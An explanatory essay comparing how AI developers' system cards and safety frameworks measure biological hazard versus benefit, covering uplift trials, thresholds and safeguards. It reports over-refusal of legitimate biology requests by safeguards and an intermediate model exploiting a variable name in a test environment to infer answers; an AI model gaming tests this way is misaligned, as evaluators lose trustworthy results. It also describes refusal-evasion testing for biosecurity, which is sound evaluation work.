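# Why frontier AI capability reports quantify biological hazard but not benefit

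## What frontier model reports are, and what counts as benefit

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish a long technical report with each major release, giving test results and describing the protections they have added. Biology makes up a substantial part of these reports, because a model that can help a researcher plan an experiment may also be able to help someone make a pathogen. Such knowledge and tools are called dual-use because people can use them for benefit or harm. Developers test harmful uses in detail and use the results to decide which protections a model needs. They measure beneficial uses less closely and rarely cite them when explaining a release decision.

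Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model released in June 2026, describes a test of how far the model could help a weapons maker. Five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an expert in operations and an experienced user of language models, used the model to construct scenarios for a catastrophic biological attack, and outside experts graded the results. Team members reported moderate to high help at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. The test estimates the right quantity, how much the model adds to what people can do, though only roughly, because Anthropic describes no comparison group working without the model.

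A vaccine maker would want to know the same about vaccines. Neither the card's chapter on biological risk nor its chapter on life-science capability contains a trial with vaccine developers. The life-science chapter does contain scores. In one set of problems, which includes working out from raw data which virus infected a sample, Mythos 5 solved 83.9% of those that human experts had also solved. That score is useful, but nobody could calculate from it how many months the model would save on a vaccine project.

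One exercise in the card had a benign goal. Six PhD biologists, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered strain of the fungus that causes rice blast, a crop disease. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, though no team tested this by attempting the task without the model. Two of the three teams that lacked a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Of everything in the card's biology chapters, this exercise comes closest to measuring how much the model helps legitimate scientists. Anthropic placed it in the chapter on chemical and biological risk, where it counted as the strongest single sign that the model might replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new weapon.

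### The documents, their authors and their readers

A system card, which some developers call a model report, is the document a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's test results and safeguards. The June card is more than 300 pages long and covers many subjects besides biology, including cyberattacks, child safety and coding.

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy, applied to successive models, that states which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. A threshold is the level of a capability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), an issue brief from the leading developers' industry body, lists six companies with such frameworks. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly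 help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use potentially catastrophic weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon.

Anthropic also publishes a third kind of document, the risk report. While a system card is about one new model, a risk report covers all of Anthropic's models at the time of writing and explains how their capabilities, the likely threats and the safeguards combine into an overall level of risk. When a new model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, the policy requires Anthropic to also publish an analysis of that model's risks. The thresholds can change between reports. For example, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical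 weapons.

The developers' own staff run most of the evaluations. Anthropic ran the majority of its June evaluations in-house and brought in outside specialists for some of the biology, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Deloitte. Some readers check the company's reasoning. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, for example, is an outside examination of Anthropic's judgement on a successor model. Scientists who want to know whether a model would be useful to them can also read the cards, but the biological-risk chapter is not written to answer that question.

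### From a test result to a safeguard

A hazard evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe biological harm. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues describe the usual forms in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*: automated tasks such as multiple-choice questions, "red-teaming" (in which people or other models try to draw dangerous capabilities out of the model), and randomised trials in which only some participants have the model. A benefit evaluation tests whether a model helps with legitimate biology or medicine.

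Anthropic runs its hazard evaluations on several snapshots of a model, including a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards against harmful requests, because testers learn little about what a model can do when it refuses to answer. Subject experts write up the findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how the new model changes the existing risk assessment.

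In June Anthropic decided to treat Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which brought protections including classifiers, automated filters that check incoming requests for danger. It concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models" and added new safeguards anyway. Fable 5, the public version, got further classifiers for advanced biology. In Anthropic's own apps, questions that trigger them go to an older, weaker model. Anthropic planned to give vetted users with beneficial projects the model's full biological abilities through a trusted access programme, which has fewer restrictions than the public version.

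Safeguards depend less strictly on crossing a threshold than the frameworks might suggest. A model close to the threshold can prompt new safeguards, which can then carry over to the next model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, again places the model below CB-2 and keeps the same expanded biological safeguards. In the commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the November model had not reached CB-2, but called such close judgements "a function of vibes" and asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. The tests inform the decision, but it is not calculated from their results.

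Benefit enters this process mostly when developers decide how tight the safeguards should be. The trusted access programme exists because some biological work is worth enabling. In its announcement of the June release, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic conceded that it had set the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Declining or blocking a legitimate request because it resembles a dangerous one is called over-refusal. Anthropic said the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85% while still barring dual-use work such as virology. These are real concessions to legitimate users, but the figures count only interruptions, so a blocked homework question counts the same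 as a blocked step in a drug programme.

### Capability, uplift and risk

A capability is something a model can do on a defined task under test conditions. A hazard is a potential source of harm, however likely that harm is. Here the hazard is that a model could help someone cause severe biological harm.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they already have. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose to express it as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is people's performance with the AI and H is people's performance without it. A ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing. If people cannot do the task without the AI, H is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a warning that the model has made a new kind of actor dangerous. They recommend at least three conditions in every trial: people alone with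 ordinary tools such as web search, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The AI-alone condition is meant to show whether participants contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer.

Few developers had tried this by mid-2025. *Human uplift trials* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, compared seven companies and found that only Anthropic had reported a human trial of uplift for biological weapons. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring such a weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed.

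Risk combines the likelihood and severity of a harm. The relevant risk for a release is usually marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing technology and information.

On a multiple-choice virology test with images, Anthropic reports a score of 0.56 for Mythos 5, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. This score measures the model's capability. The model provides uplift only if a person using it gets further than a person using a search engine, which depends partly on the person. Anthropic found that the model's scientific performance dropped off quickly when users steered it poorly.

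As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker must first find a correct protocol and then carry it out in a laboratory. The chance of finding the protocol is 1 in 10 with a search engine and 5 in 10 with the model. The chance of success in the laboratory is 1 in 100 either way. Uplift is fivefold, and the overall chance of success rises from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000. The model would add one successful attack every 25 years if ten people a year made a serious attempt, and none if nobody tried. Calculating marginal risk would also require multiplying by the damage an attack does, and each of these inputs is much harder to know than the test score. The Frontier Model Forum argues that information alone may not get an attacker past the need for a laboratory and dangerous materials, so crossing the usual threshold should mainly prompt further assessment or safeguards.

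The same reasoning applies to a vaccine. If a model cuts the time to design a candidate from five months to one, uplift on that task is also fivefold. If clinical trials still take five years, the vaccine arrives after 61 months instead of 65.

### Two scales

Benefit, then, can appear in a report at three levels, and each has a counterpart on the side of hazard.

| Level | Benefit | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
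| Scores | The model's results on useful tasks, such as finding the error in a laboratory protocol | The model's results on tasks that a weapons maker would have to complete |
| Uplift | How much better legitimate researchers do with the model than with existing tools | How much better attackers, or volunteers standing in for them, do with the model than with existing tools |
| Consequences | Outcomes, such as treatments found or lives saved | Expected harm: the likelihood of attacks multiplied by the damage they would do |

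The same test score can be evidence of both hazard and benefit. In one of Anthropic's hazard evaluations, the model predicts which altered versions of a harmless virus will still assemble correctly. Gene therapists use that virus to carry DNA into patients' cells, and the test sequences came from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. The result appears in the risk chapter because the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

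The bottom row is not quite symmetrical, because developers have to estimate expected harm before anything has happened, whereas treatments and lives saved can be counted only afterwards. A fair counterpart to expected harm at release would be expected benefit, which is also an estimate.

The June card reports scores for both harm and benefit, so the complaint that developers count harm and ignore good is too broad. But the card gives no numbers for the consequences of either. Anthropic describes the catastrophic risk from novel weapons in words, as "low, but higher than for any previous model", and the life-science chapter contains no estimate of treatments developed or lives saved. The company made its claim about medicine in the launch announcement, which says in general terms that its models are "speeding up the development of new therapeutics".

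The clearest gap is in uplift. The card reports trials of what people could do towards an attack, and it presents its one exercise with a benign goal as evidence of danger. The November card for Mythos 5.2 has similar exercises on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model. That estimate is also part of the assessment of biological threats.

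The claim therefore has two parts. First, developers report uplift for attackers, at least roughly, but seldom report uplift for legitimate researchers as a benefit. Second, they use hazard scores and hazard uplift to help set the terms of a model's release, but give benefit results, at any level, no stated role in that decision. A simple lack of method is unlikely to explain the first part. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that researchers who study how people work with computers have run controlled experiments for decades, almost all on benign tasks such as writing and medical decisions.

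## What recent reports measure about biology

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three of the most detailed model reports of spring 2025 with STREAM, a framework for reporting chemical and biological tests. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed and colleagues checked which details of the test methods each report included or omitted, because outsiders can hardly review a test without knowing how the developer ran it. They looked at tests for misuse and did not examine whether any of the three models could help a working biologist.

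By June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both publishing scores on useful biology, though not in every system card. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 has a section on the life sciences. OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind-5.5 for biologists and drug developers and offers it only to approved organisations, and the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) has a chapter headed "Beneficial Capability Evaluations". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September for a general-purpose model, has no equivalent chapter. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, adds several tests that resemble ordinary research, but places them in its assessment of dangerous capabilities.

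OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two biological thresholds that roughly parallel Anthropic's. A model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention.

| Report (2026) | Hazard tests | Useful-biology tests | Tests with people | Stated effect on release |
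|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June | Expert red-teaming, virology tasks, design of biological sequences | Seven groups of life-science tests, plus healthcare tests | Hazard: five teams planning an attack, with no comparison group, and ten chemists, three of them without the model. Benign: six teams defending a crop, with no comparison group | Hazard results led to extra biology filters and vetted access. Life-science scores have no stated role |
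| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, June | Six automated tests | Four sets of research tasks | None reported | Hazard results put the model at High, with access for approved organisations only. Benefit scores have no stated role |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September | Four tests for High, four for Critical, two on their way out | Health conversations | Hazard: a mention of earlier laboratory studies. Benign: none | Hazard results put the model at High |
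| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Tests for High and Critical, plus exploratory tests | Some of the exploratory tests could count | Hazard: two pandemic scientists probing for new threats | Hazard results put the model at High |

### Scores on useful work

Anthropic's June card has about sixteen pages of weapons-risk evaluations, starting on page 19, and fewer than five pages on life science, starting on page 302. Anthropic says the life-science section tests "capabilities that drive beneficial applications in basic research and drug development" and complements the weapons-risk tests, which focus on misuse. The life-science results include the following, in per cent. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's previous most capable model, and Opus 4.8 took over at launch when Fable 5's safeguards stopped a question.

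| Task | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles in raw biological data that human experts had solved | 83.9 | 82.6 | 80.4 |
| Puzzles in raw biological data that human experts had not solved | 46.1 | 29.6 | 40.0 |
| Analysing gene activity across a slice of tissue | 69.2 | 63.5 | 66.6 |
| Analysing gene activity in single cells | 59.3 | 58.2 | 58.2 |
| Inferring what a biological molecule does from its structure | 87.2 | 81.6 | 79.0 |
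| Ranking mutant proteins by how well they work (rank correlation) | 44.8 | 43.1 | 39.6 |
| Organic chemistry | 90.1 | 86.5 | 86.2 |
| Finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols | 66.7 | 69.6 | 59.6 |
| Answering questions from patents | 79.8 | 64.3 | 68.8 |
| Answering questions from clinical-trial records | 91.2 | 86.3 | 85.3 |

Mythos 5 did much better than Mythos Preview on the puzzles that human experts had failed to solve, but it barely improved at analysing single cells and got slightly worse at fixing protocols. A laboratory could use these scores to choose between Claude models, but would find it harder to decide whether to use one at all, because Anthropic compares the scores only with those of earlier Claude models. The section doesn't report how well trained biologists do at the same tasks, except by separating the puzzles that human experts solved from those they didn't.

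The scores are also for Mythos 5, which few people can use. According to Anthropic, the public Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 when its safety classifiers are not triggered, and about as well as Opus 4.8 when they are. The right-hand column was therefore the better guide for biologists whose questions triggered the classifiers at launch. In Fable 5's programming interface, however, a triggered classifier blocked the request by default.

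The same card has a separate section on healthcare. One test, HealthBench, contains 5,000 conversations about patients' health, which graders mark against more than 48,000 criteria written by experts. In another, the model handles insurance approvals and appeals in simulated hospital software. These tests evaluate benefit too, but they cover advice and paperwork and would not help predict whether the model will speed up drug discovery.

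GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is GPT-5.5 with extra training on life-science data, and OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. Its four benefit tests stay close to the work of a drug company:

- The medicinal chemistry test includes predicting how potent or toxic a molecule will be and how the body will absorb it.
- The genomics test gives the model realistic data and leaves it to plan the analysis, check the data's quality and reach an answer.
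- LifeSciBench uses tasks from practising researchers, with outside experts as judges.
- Labwork Bench asks how changes to real laboratory protocols will affect the results.

The model scored 63.2% on Labwork Bench, compared with 55.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026), which covers the model's successor, again separates beneficial evaluations from hazard evaluations, although it no longer gives Labwork Bench its own heading.

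OpenAI publishes most such results for its general-purpose models outside their system cards. In the GPT-6 Astra card, the chapters before the risk assessment include one on health but none on biological research. Yet in November OpenAI published *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks and discusses how GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) relays the company's belief that GPT-6.2 Astra is the world's best model for scientists, along with a record score on a test that involves interpreting real biological data. The lack of a life-science chapter in a system card is therefore poor evidence that the developer ran no such tests, but readers who want to see both the hazards and the benefits have to consult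 separate publications.

### How developers read the two kinds of score

Most hazard scores are reported with a level that would cause concern. For the tests that bear on its High threshold, OpenAI bases this level on the performance of human experts. On three of the four tests, it is the score achieved by an expert near the top fifth of the group. On the fourth, which tests practical knowledge, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would earn. OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with PhDs to set the level for one of the two protocol tests and 12 for the other. GPT-6 Astra's results, in per cent, were as follows.

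| Test | Score | Score if refusals count as correct | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 55.8 | 63.1 | 31 |
| Fixing errors in published protocols | 41.4 | 45.4 | 54 |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63.3 | 90.0 | 80 |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4 | 63.5 | 36.4 |

Because three results were above the warning level, OpenAI decided to treat the model as High as a precaution. It also suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to be informative and may retire them. The tests are still imprecise, but readers can at least compare a score of 48% with an expert's. Anthropic's life-science section has no human scores for comparison, although its weapons-risk section does. For the latter, Anthropic compared the model's ability to design RNA sequences with the results of 57 people from the top of the American labour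 market in machine learning for biology. On the part of the test about predicting how well sequences work, Mythos 5 scored above the 90th percentile of the human participants.

GPT-6 Astra scores 63.3% on the test of practical knowledge if refusals count as failures and 90.0% if they count as correct. The test has 60 questions, so the gap is 16 questions that the model declined or did not fully answer. OpenAI counts these as correct because it wants an upper limit on what the model knows, and an attacker might find a way round the refusal. That is sensible for a hazard evaluation, but a benefit evaluation should count them as failures, because a scientist who asks one of those questions gets little or no help. The two score columns in the table are close to a benefit score and a hazard score for the same answers, except that the questions are about making biological threats.

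This supports part of OpenAI's reason for keeping the two kinds of test separate. In the Rosalind card, OpenAI explains that its beneficial evaluations measure how well the model does the research work it was designed for, while its hazard evaluations measure "related but distinct" capabilities. The company interprets the hazard results against severe-harm thresholds "to inform safeguards and deployment decisions". Evaluators should err toward overestimating dangerous capabilities and underestimating useful ones, so a single combined score would serve neither purpose. This justifies having two scores, but it doesn't explain why only one of them should inform the decision to deploy.

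Benefit did affect the Rosalind release, through OpenAI's vetting of customers. OpenAI relied mainly on this vetting and chose not to use the automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on its flagship models. An organisation must show that it does legitimate research with public benefit, has a credible use for the model and can keep it secure. OpenAI is therefore judging the customer's purpose, and nothing in the card suggests that a score of 50% or 80% on Labwork Bench would have changed the terms. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approved the plan because it found that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

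Hazard results can change a model within days. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group received early versions of the model on 26 October. One test asks for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, and by 6 November it had an updated version that refused every request. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Versions with full safeguards had blocked the requests throughout, so OpenAI was repairing a second layer of protection, but an outside tester's result still led to a new version of the model. Neither the Rosalind card nor Anthropic's June card describes a case in which the developer held a model back because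 it scored poorly on useful work, or loosened a safeguard because it scored well.

The final rating does not simply follow the scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that results were slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra's on the tests for High and slightly higher on the tests for Critical. OpenAI kept its rating at High.

### One skill in both columns

In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI treats the ability to repair failed experiments as a warning sign. Anthropic lists the same ability among its life-science results, and so does OpenAI in the Rosalind card, since Labwork Bench covers troubleshooting. Some of the tests also share an origin. OpenAI built its hazard test on published protocols from ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, a collection that the research organisation FutureHouse created to measure how well language models handle biology research. Anthropic reports results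 from the collection's successor, LABBench2, as evidence of benefit, including the scores on patents and clinical trials.

The ability to predict how a mutation will affect a protein is also tested as both a benefit and a risk. Anthropic's benefit test uses laboratory measurements from ProteinGym, a public benchmark. OpenAI tested a similar skill using unpublished measurements of SHP2, a well-studied human protein, supplied by a company that produces data for drug discovery. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40, where 1 would be a perfect prediction, and OpenAI set the warning level for its Critical threshold at 0.60. OpenAI says that SHP2 is not a biological threat and that such predictions "could reduce trial and error in protein engineering", but it treats the skill as a stand-in for some kinds of dual-use design. ProteinGym also appears in Anthropic's weapons-risk section, where the model could train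 on the benchmark's public data in some runs of the test on gene-therapy viruses.

One of two tests that OpenAI is retiring shows how little a hazard score may reveal about either hazard or benefit. The model had to pick out the single protein that binds to a target from five similar candidates, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0%. Picking one candidate at random should succeed about a fifth of the time, so the zero probably reflects how Astra handled the task more than what it knows about proteins. OpenAI also found that some intermediate versions of the model had inferred from a variable name in the test environment that only one answer was correct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November, reports laboratory evidence that proteins designed with GPT-6 models bind to five different targets. This does not contradict the earlier result, because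 designing a new protein is a different task from choosing among five. But a reader who relied on the score of zero would have badly underestimated what these models can do with binding proteins, whether beneficial or harmful.

In the other test OpenAI is retiring, the model designs DNA that binds strongly to proteins that switch genes on and off. OpenAI notes that this ability could let researchers control gene activity more precisely. GPT-6 Astra beat a simple, freely available program in only 11.3% of cases, far short of the 90% that would have caused concern. OpenAI is retiring the test because the designs were scored by another computer model rather than by laboratory experiment. Over time, a higher score might have meant only that Astra had learned to copy that model's mistakes. A benefit evaluation scored the same way would have the same flaw.

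The newest tests are harder still to classify. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of three of them:

- Bio-Probe asks the model to estimate how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, and OpenAI's stated purpose is to explore whether a model could help researchers choose which hypotheses to test.
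- EUREKA-Bench asks the model to invent new computational methods for biology, and grades their accuracy and novelty separately. OpenAI includes it because open-ended creativity could lead to threats that are hard to anticipate.
- A simulated laboratory, from the company Sequitur Research, measures how much of a multi-week project the model can carry out alone. The project involves changing the DNA of three harmless organisms, and the model has to recover from its own experimental mistakes.

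The purpose OpenAI gives for Bio-Probe would suit a chapter on benefits. OpenAI has not yet set a level at which success in the simulated laboratory would cause concern. For now, the result simply describes what the model can do, and it would be as useful to a pharmaceutical company as to a biosecurity office. The same is true of one of SecureBio's tests, in which the model rebuilds published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards reached between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published performance, so it outperformed the original tool on at least one task.

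Training that makes a model more useful for life science also seems to raise its scores on hazard tests. OpenAI did not specifically train GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in virology or in creating biological threats, but the model matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every hazard test except one on virology. The extra life-science training is the obvious explanation for the gains, though OpenAI did not isolate its effect on each test.

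Developers already measure some of the benefit but report it under hazard, and a company could add several pages to its life-science chapter using results it already has. But the hazard tests are a poor sample of what most biologists do, because they favour virology and the steps where a weapons maker would get stuck. Developers also often run them on versions of the model that the public never gets. SecureBio runs a test called BioTIER, which checks that a model refuses dangerous questions and answers harmless ones. It is unusual in scoring both, but for the harmless questions it records only whether the model complied, not whether the answer helped.

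### The crop-defence exercise

Anthropic's rice-blast exercise is the most striking example of a useful result reported as evidence of hazard. Two of the three generalist pairs scored higher on both scientific quality and feasibility than all three pairs that included a plant-disease specialist, although two of the specialists were world-leading experts on rice blast or on resistance to it. Anthropic took this to suggest that access to Mythos 5 had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge", and counted it as the strongest single sign that the model might have reached CB-2.

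A benign task has advantages as a test of danger because leading specialists can take part without helping to design a weapon, and the model has no reason to refuse. CB-2 is also explicitly about replacing expertise, so one would look for a generalist using the model to outperform a specialist. However, this result has two weaknesses as evidence for Anthropic's interpretation.

Generalist teams took the top two places, but with only six teams, this is modest evidence that specialists lost their advantage. If specialist knowledge made no difference, every ranking of the teams would be equally likely, and the chance of this result would be 3/6 × 2/5, or 1 in 5. If specialists kept a clear advantage even with the model, and would beat a generalist two times out of three, the chance would be 3/9 × 2/8, or 1 in 12, under a standard model of rankings that gives each specialist team twice the weight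 of a generalist team. The result is therefore 2.4 times as likely if the advantage has gone as it is if an advantage of that size remains. A reader who first thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put about 70% on the advantage having gone.

Even that overstates the result, because nobody did the exercise without the model. To show that Mythos 5 removed the specialists' advantage, Anthropic would need to know that they had one on this task, with these graders and in this amount of time. It seems likely that a world expert on rice blast would normally write a better plan against it than a general microbiologist, but the exercise did not test this. It also cannot separate the model's contribution from that of the language-model experts, who were on every team.

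The other weakness is the inference from crops to weapons. CB-2 requires that a team could get from design to deployment, including testing, formulation and dissemination, but the exercise ended with a written plan. In Anthropic's more direct test, where five teams planned a catastrophic attack, every plan had critical gaps. That test used an earlier version of the model and teams with different skills, so the two are only loosely comparable, but its results hardly suggest that a model's success at protecting rice would fully transfer to weapons. Anthropic was aware of most of this. It listed the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement as reasons for placing it below CB-2, admitted that it could not check whether the biological designs would work, and gave less weight to impressive results from short tests because AI systems tend to do worse in practice.

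So the result justifies concern but not much confidence, and Anthropic used it in roughly that way. A developer can reasonably add safeguards on weak evidence when the possible harm is catastrophic. Leaving the result out of the account of benefit is harder to defend. Skill at designing a crop defence is evidence of danger only if it transfers to designing a weapon, but no such transfer is needed for it to be evidence that the model helps people protect crops.

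The graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken an average of 72.5 working days. The teams took 16 hours, or two working days, which implies a speed-up of about 36 times. If the graders meant working days for one person, their estimate should be compared with the four days that two people spent, and the speed-up falls to about 18 times. Using their lowest estimate, 40 days, it falls to 10. These are guesses about work that nobody did, and they cover only planning, not the growing seasons and field trials that would follow. But a tenfold saving of time on planning would interest any agricultural research institute, and the estimate appears only in the chapter on weapons.

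### What is still missing at each level

Some models now have scores on useful biology, which was the easiest gap to fill. Most of these scores still come without a comparison to biologists' own performance or a measure of how the public safeguards change them. OpenAI also scatters the scores for its general-purpose models across launch announcements and research posts, separately from the hazard results for the same models.

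The reports contain little measurement of uplift, either for attackers or for legitimate researchers. The only trial with a comparison group in Anthropic's June card concerned chemical weapons. Seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports that the model provided significant uplift but gives no figure. OpenAI refers to earlier laboratory studies of uplift and says that further studies may change its view of GPT-6 Astra, but it bases its rating mainly on automated tests. Developers therefore know less about how much their models help attackers than one might expect from the number of hazard tests. None of these cards includes a controlled comparison for legitimate research. Anthropic's rice exercise had a realistic task, qualified participants and independent graders, and would have provided one if a few more teams had worked without the model.

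OpenAI's cards cover consequences no more fully than Anthropic's. They put harm into categories such as High but have no category for expected benefit. Some of the newer tests could help to estimate that benefit. Bio-Probe, for example, tries to measure whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. If a model can do this, a laboratory could work out how many experiments it could skip. OpenAI has only begun to collect the data for that calculation, with 21 results from seven academics.

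## Safety frameworks that set thresholds for harm only

Even if OpenAI finished that work and could say how many experiments a model would save a laboratory, its rules for releasing models would give no guidance on what to do with the number, because its safety framework has thresholds for danger but none for usefulness. Developers may simply test what their rules require, which would explain why benefit has no stated part in release decisions. This explanation fits OpenAI well, but it fits Anthropic and Meta less well because their frameworks both mention weighing benefits against risks.

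### From threat model to release

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. The frameworks differ in detail but follow much the same sequence, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out clearly. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that a new version was coming, but OpenAI was still applying the existing framework in September.

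The sequence starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to a particular harm. OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the harm meets five conditions:

- There is a plausible causal path to it.
- Tests can track the capability behind it.
- It is severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Nobody could cause it in the same way with existing tools alone.
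- It is either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Benefit is irrelevant at this step because the number of vaccines a model could help design does not affect whether a route to a pandemic exists.

OpenAI then sets a capability threshold. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. For CB-2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline, and it counts only weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A benefit figure could help in deciding how much assistance counts as meaningful, because a lower threshold means restricting more models, which affects more scientists.

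Benefit should play no part in the next step, evaluation. Whether a model helps a novice is a factual question, and testers would have a reason to be lenient if they knew a valuable product depended on the answer.

The result determines the safeguards. At High, OpenAI requires protections against misuse before outside release, and security controls against theft. At Critical, it halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A benefit figure would be most useful here, because several sets of safeguards may reduce the risk enough but block very different amounts of legitimate research. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, takes the usual approach. To pass BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal test, a model must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of dangerous requests, and at least 40% when the requests use typical tricks to get around refusals. The rules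 for chemistry and biology set no corresponding limit on refusing harmless requests, so a model that refused every biology question would meet the criterion.

The last step is release, and OpenAI does not deploy a model it rates High until its risks are "sufficiently minimized". The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI's stated rule refers only to risk, although a large benefit could in principle be a reason to accept more of the remaining risk.

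A model that crosses a threshold can still be released. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity, and described the stronger safeguards it would need for release. In practice, release then depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, and no amount of benefit can make up for a missing one.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follows a similar pattern, with thresholds called critical capability levels. When DeepMind introduced the first version in May 2024, it said that strict mitigations could slow innovation and that it would weigh overall benefits against risks, but the levels described only dangerous abilities.

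### How the frameworks mention benefit

| Framework | Condition for release | Mention of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Protections at least as strong as the current ones, over a wider range of uses at CB-2 | Risk reports must explain whether benefits justify the risks |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | At High, risks "sufficiently minimized" | "Discoveries and cures" appear in the description of biological capabilities, but not in the release rule |
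| Meta, February 2025 | At high risk, no release until mitigations bring the risk down to moderate | Meta will consider benefits as well as risks for models below the critical threshold |
| Meta, April 2026 | At high or critical risk, release only if mitigations bring the risk down to moderate or lower | A general section on benefits remains, but the thresholds do not refer to it |

Anthropic's policy sets thresholds only for harm, but it goes further than the other frameworks in requiring a judgement about benefit. Anthropic introduces the policy as a way to make sure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". Each risk report must also contain a "risk-benefit determination", in which Anthropic explains whether it believes that "the identified risks are justified by corresponding benefits".

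The policy requires much less evidence of benefit than of risk for that judgement. A risk report must document the threat models, the evaluations of dangerous capabilities and the safeguards, but the policy lists no evidence of benefit that the report must contain and gives no unit or method for estimating benefit. The listed tasks for outside experts who review a report include checking whether it has enough information to assess the risks and recommending ways to reduce them. They also judge the quality of the reasoning, which could cover benefit, but the policy does not direct them to check whether the benefits are as large as Anthropic believes.

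Anthropic also publishes its risk reports every three to six months, on a different schedule from the system cards that contain its life-science scores. The policy does not require Anthropic to use those scores when it weighs risks against benefits.

Anthropic's policy calls for a fuller "benefits analysis" only when the company concludes that AI developers together are imposing a high level of risk, but justifies continuing partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must then approve the report. The policy lists two benefits, which are Anthropic's mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. New medicines might count as part of the mission, but the policy does not list them.

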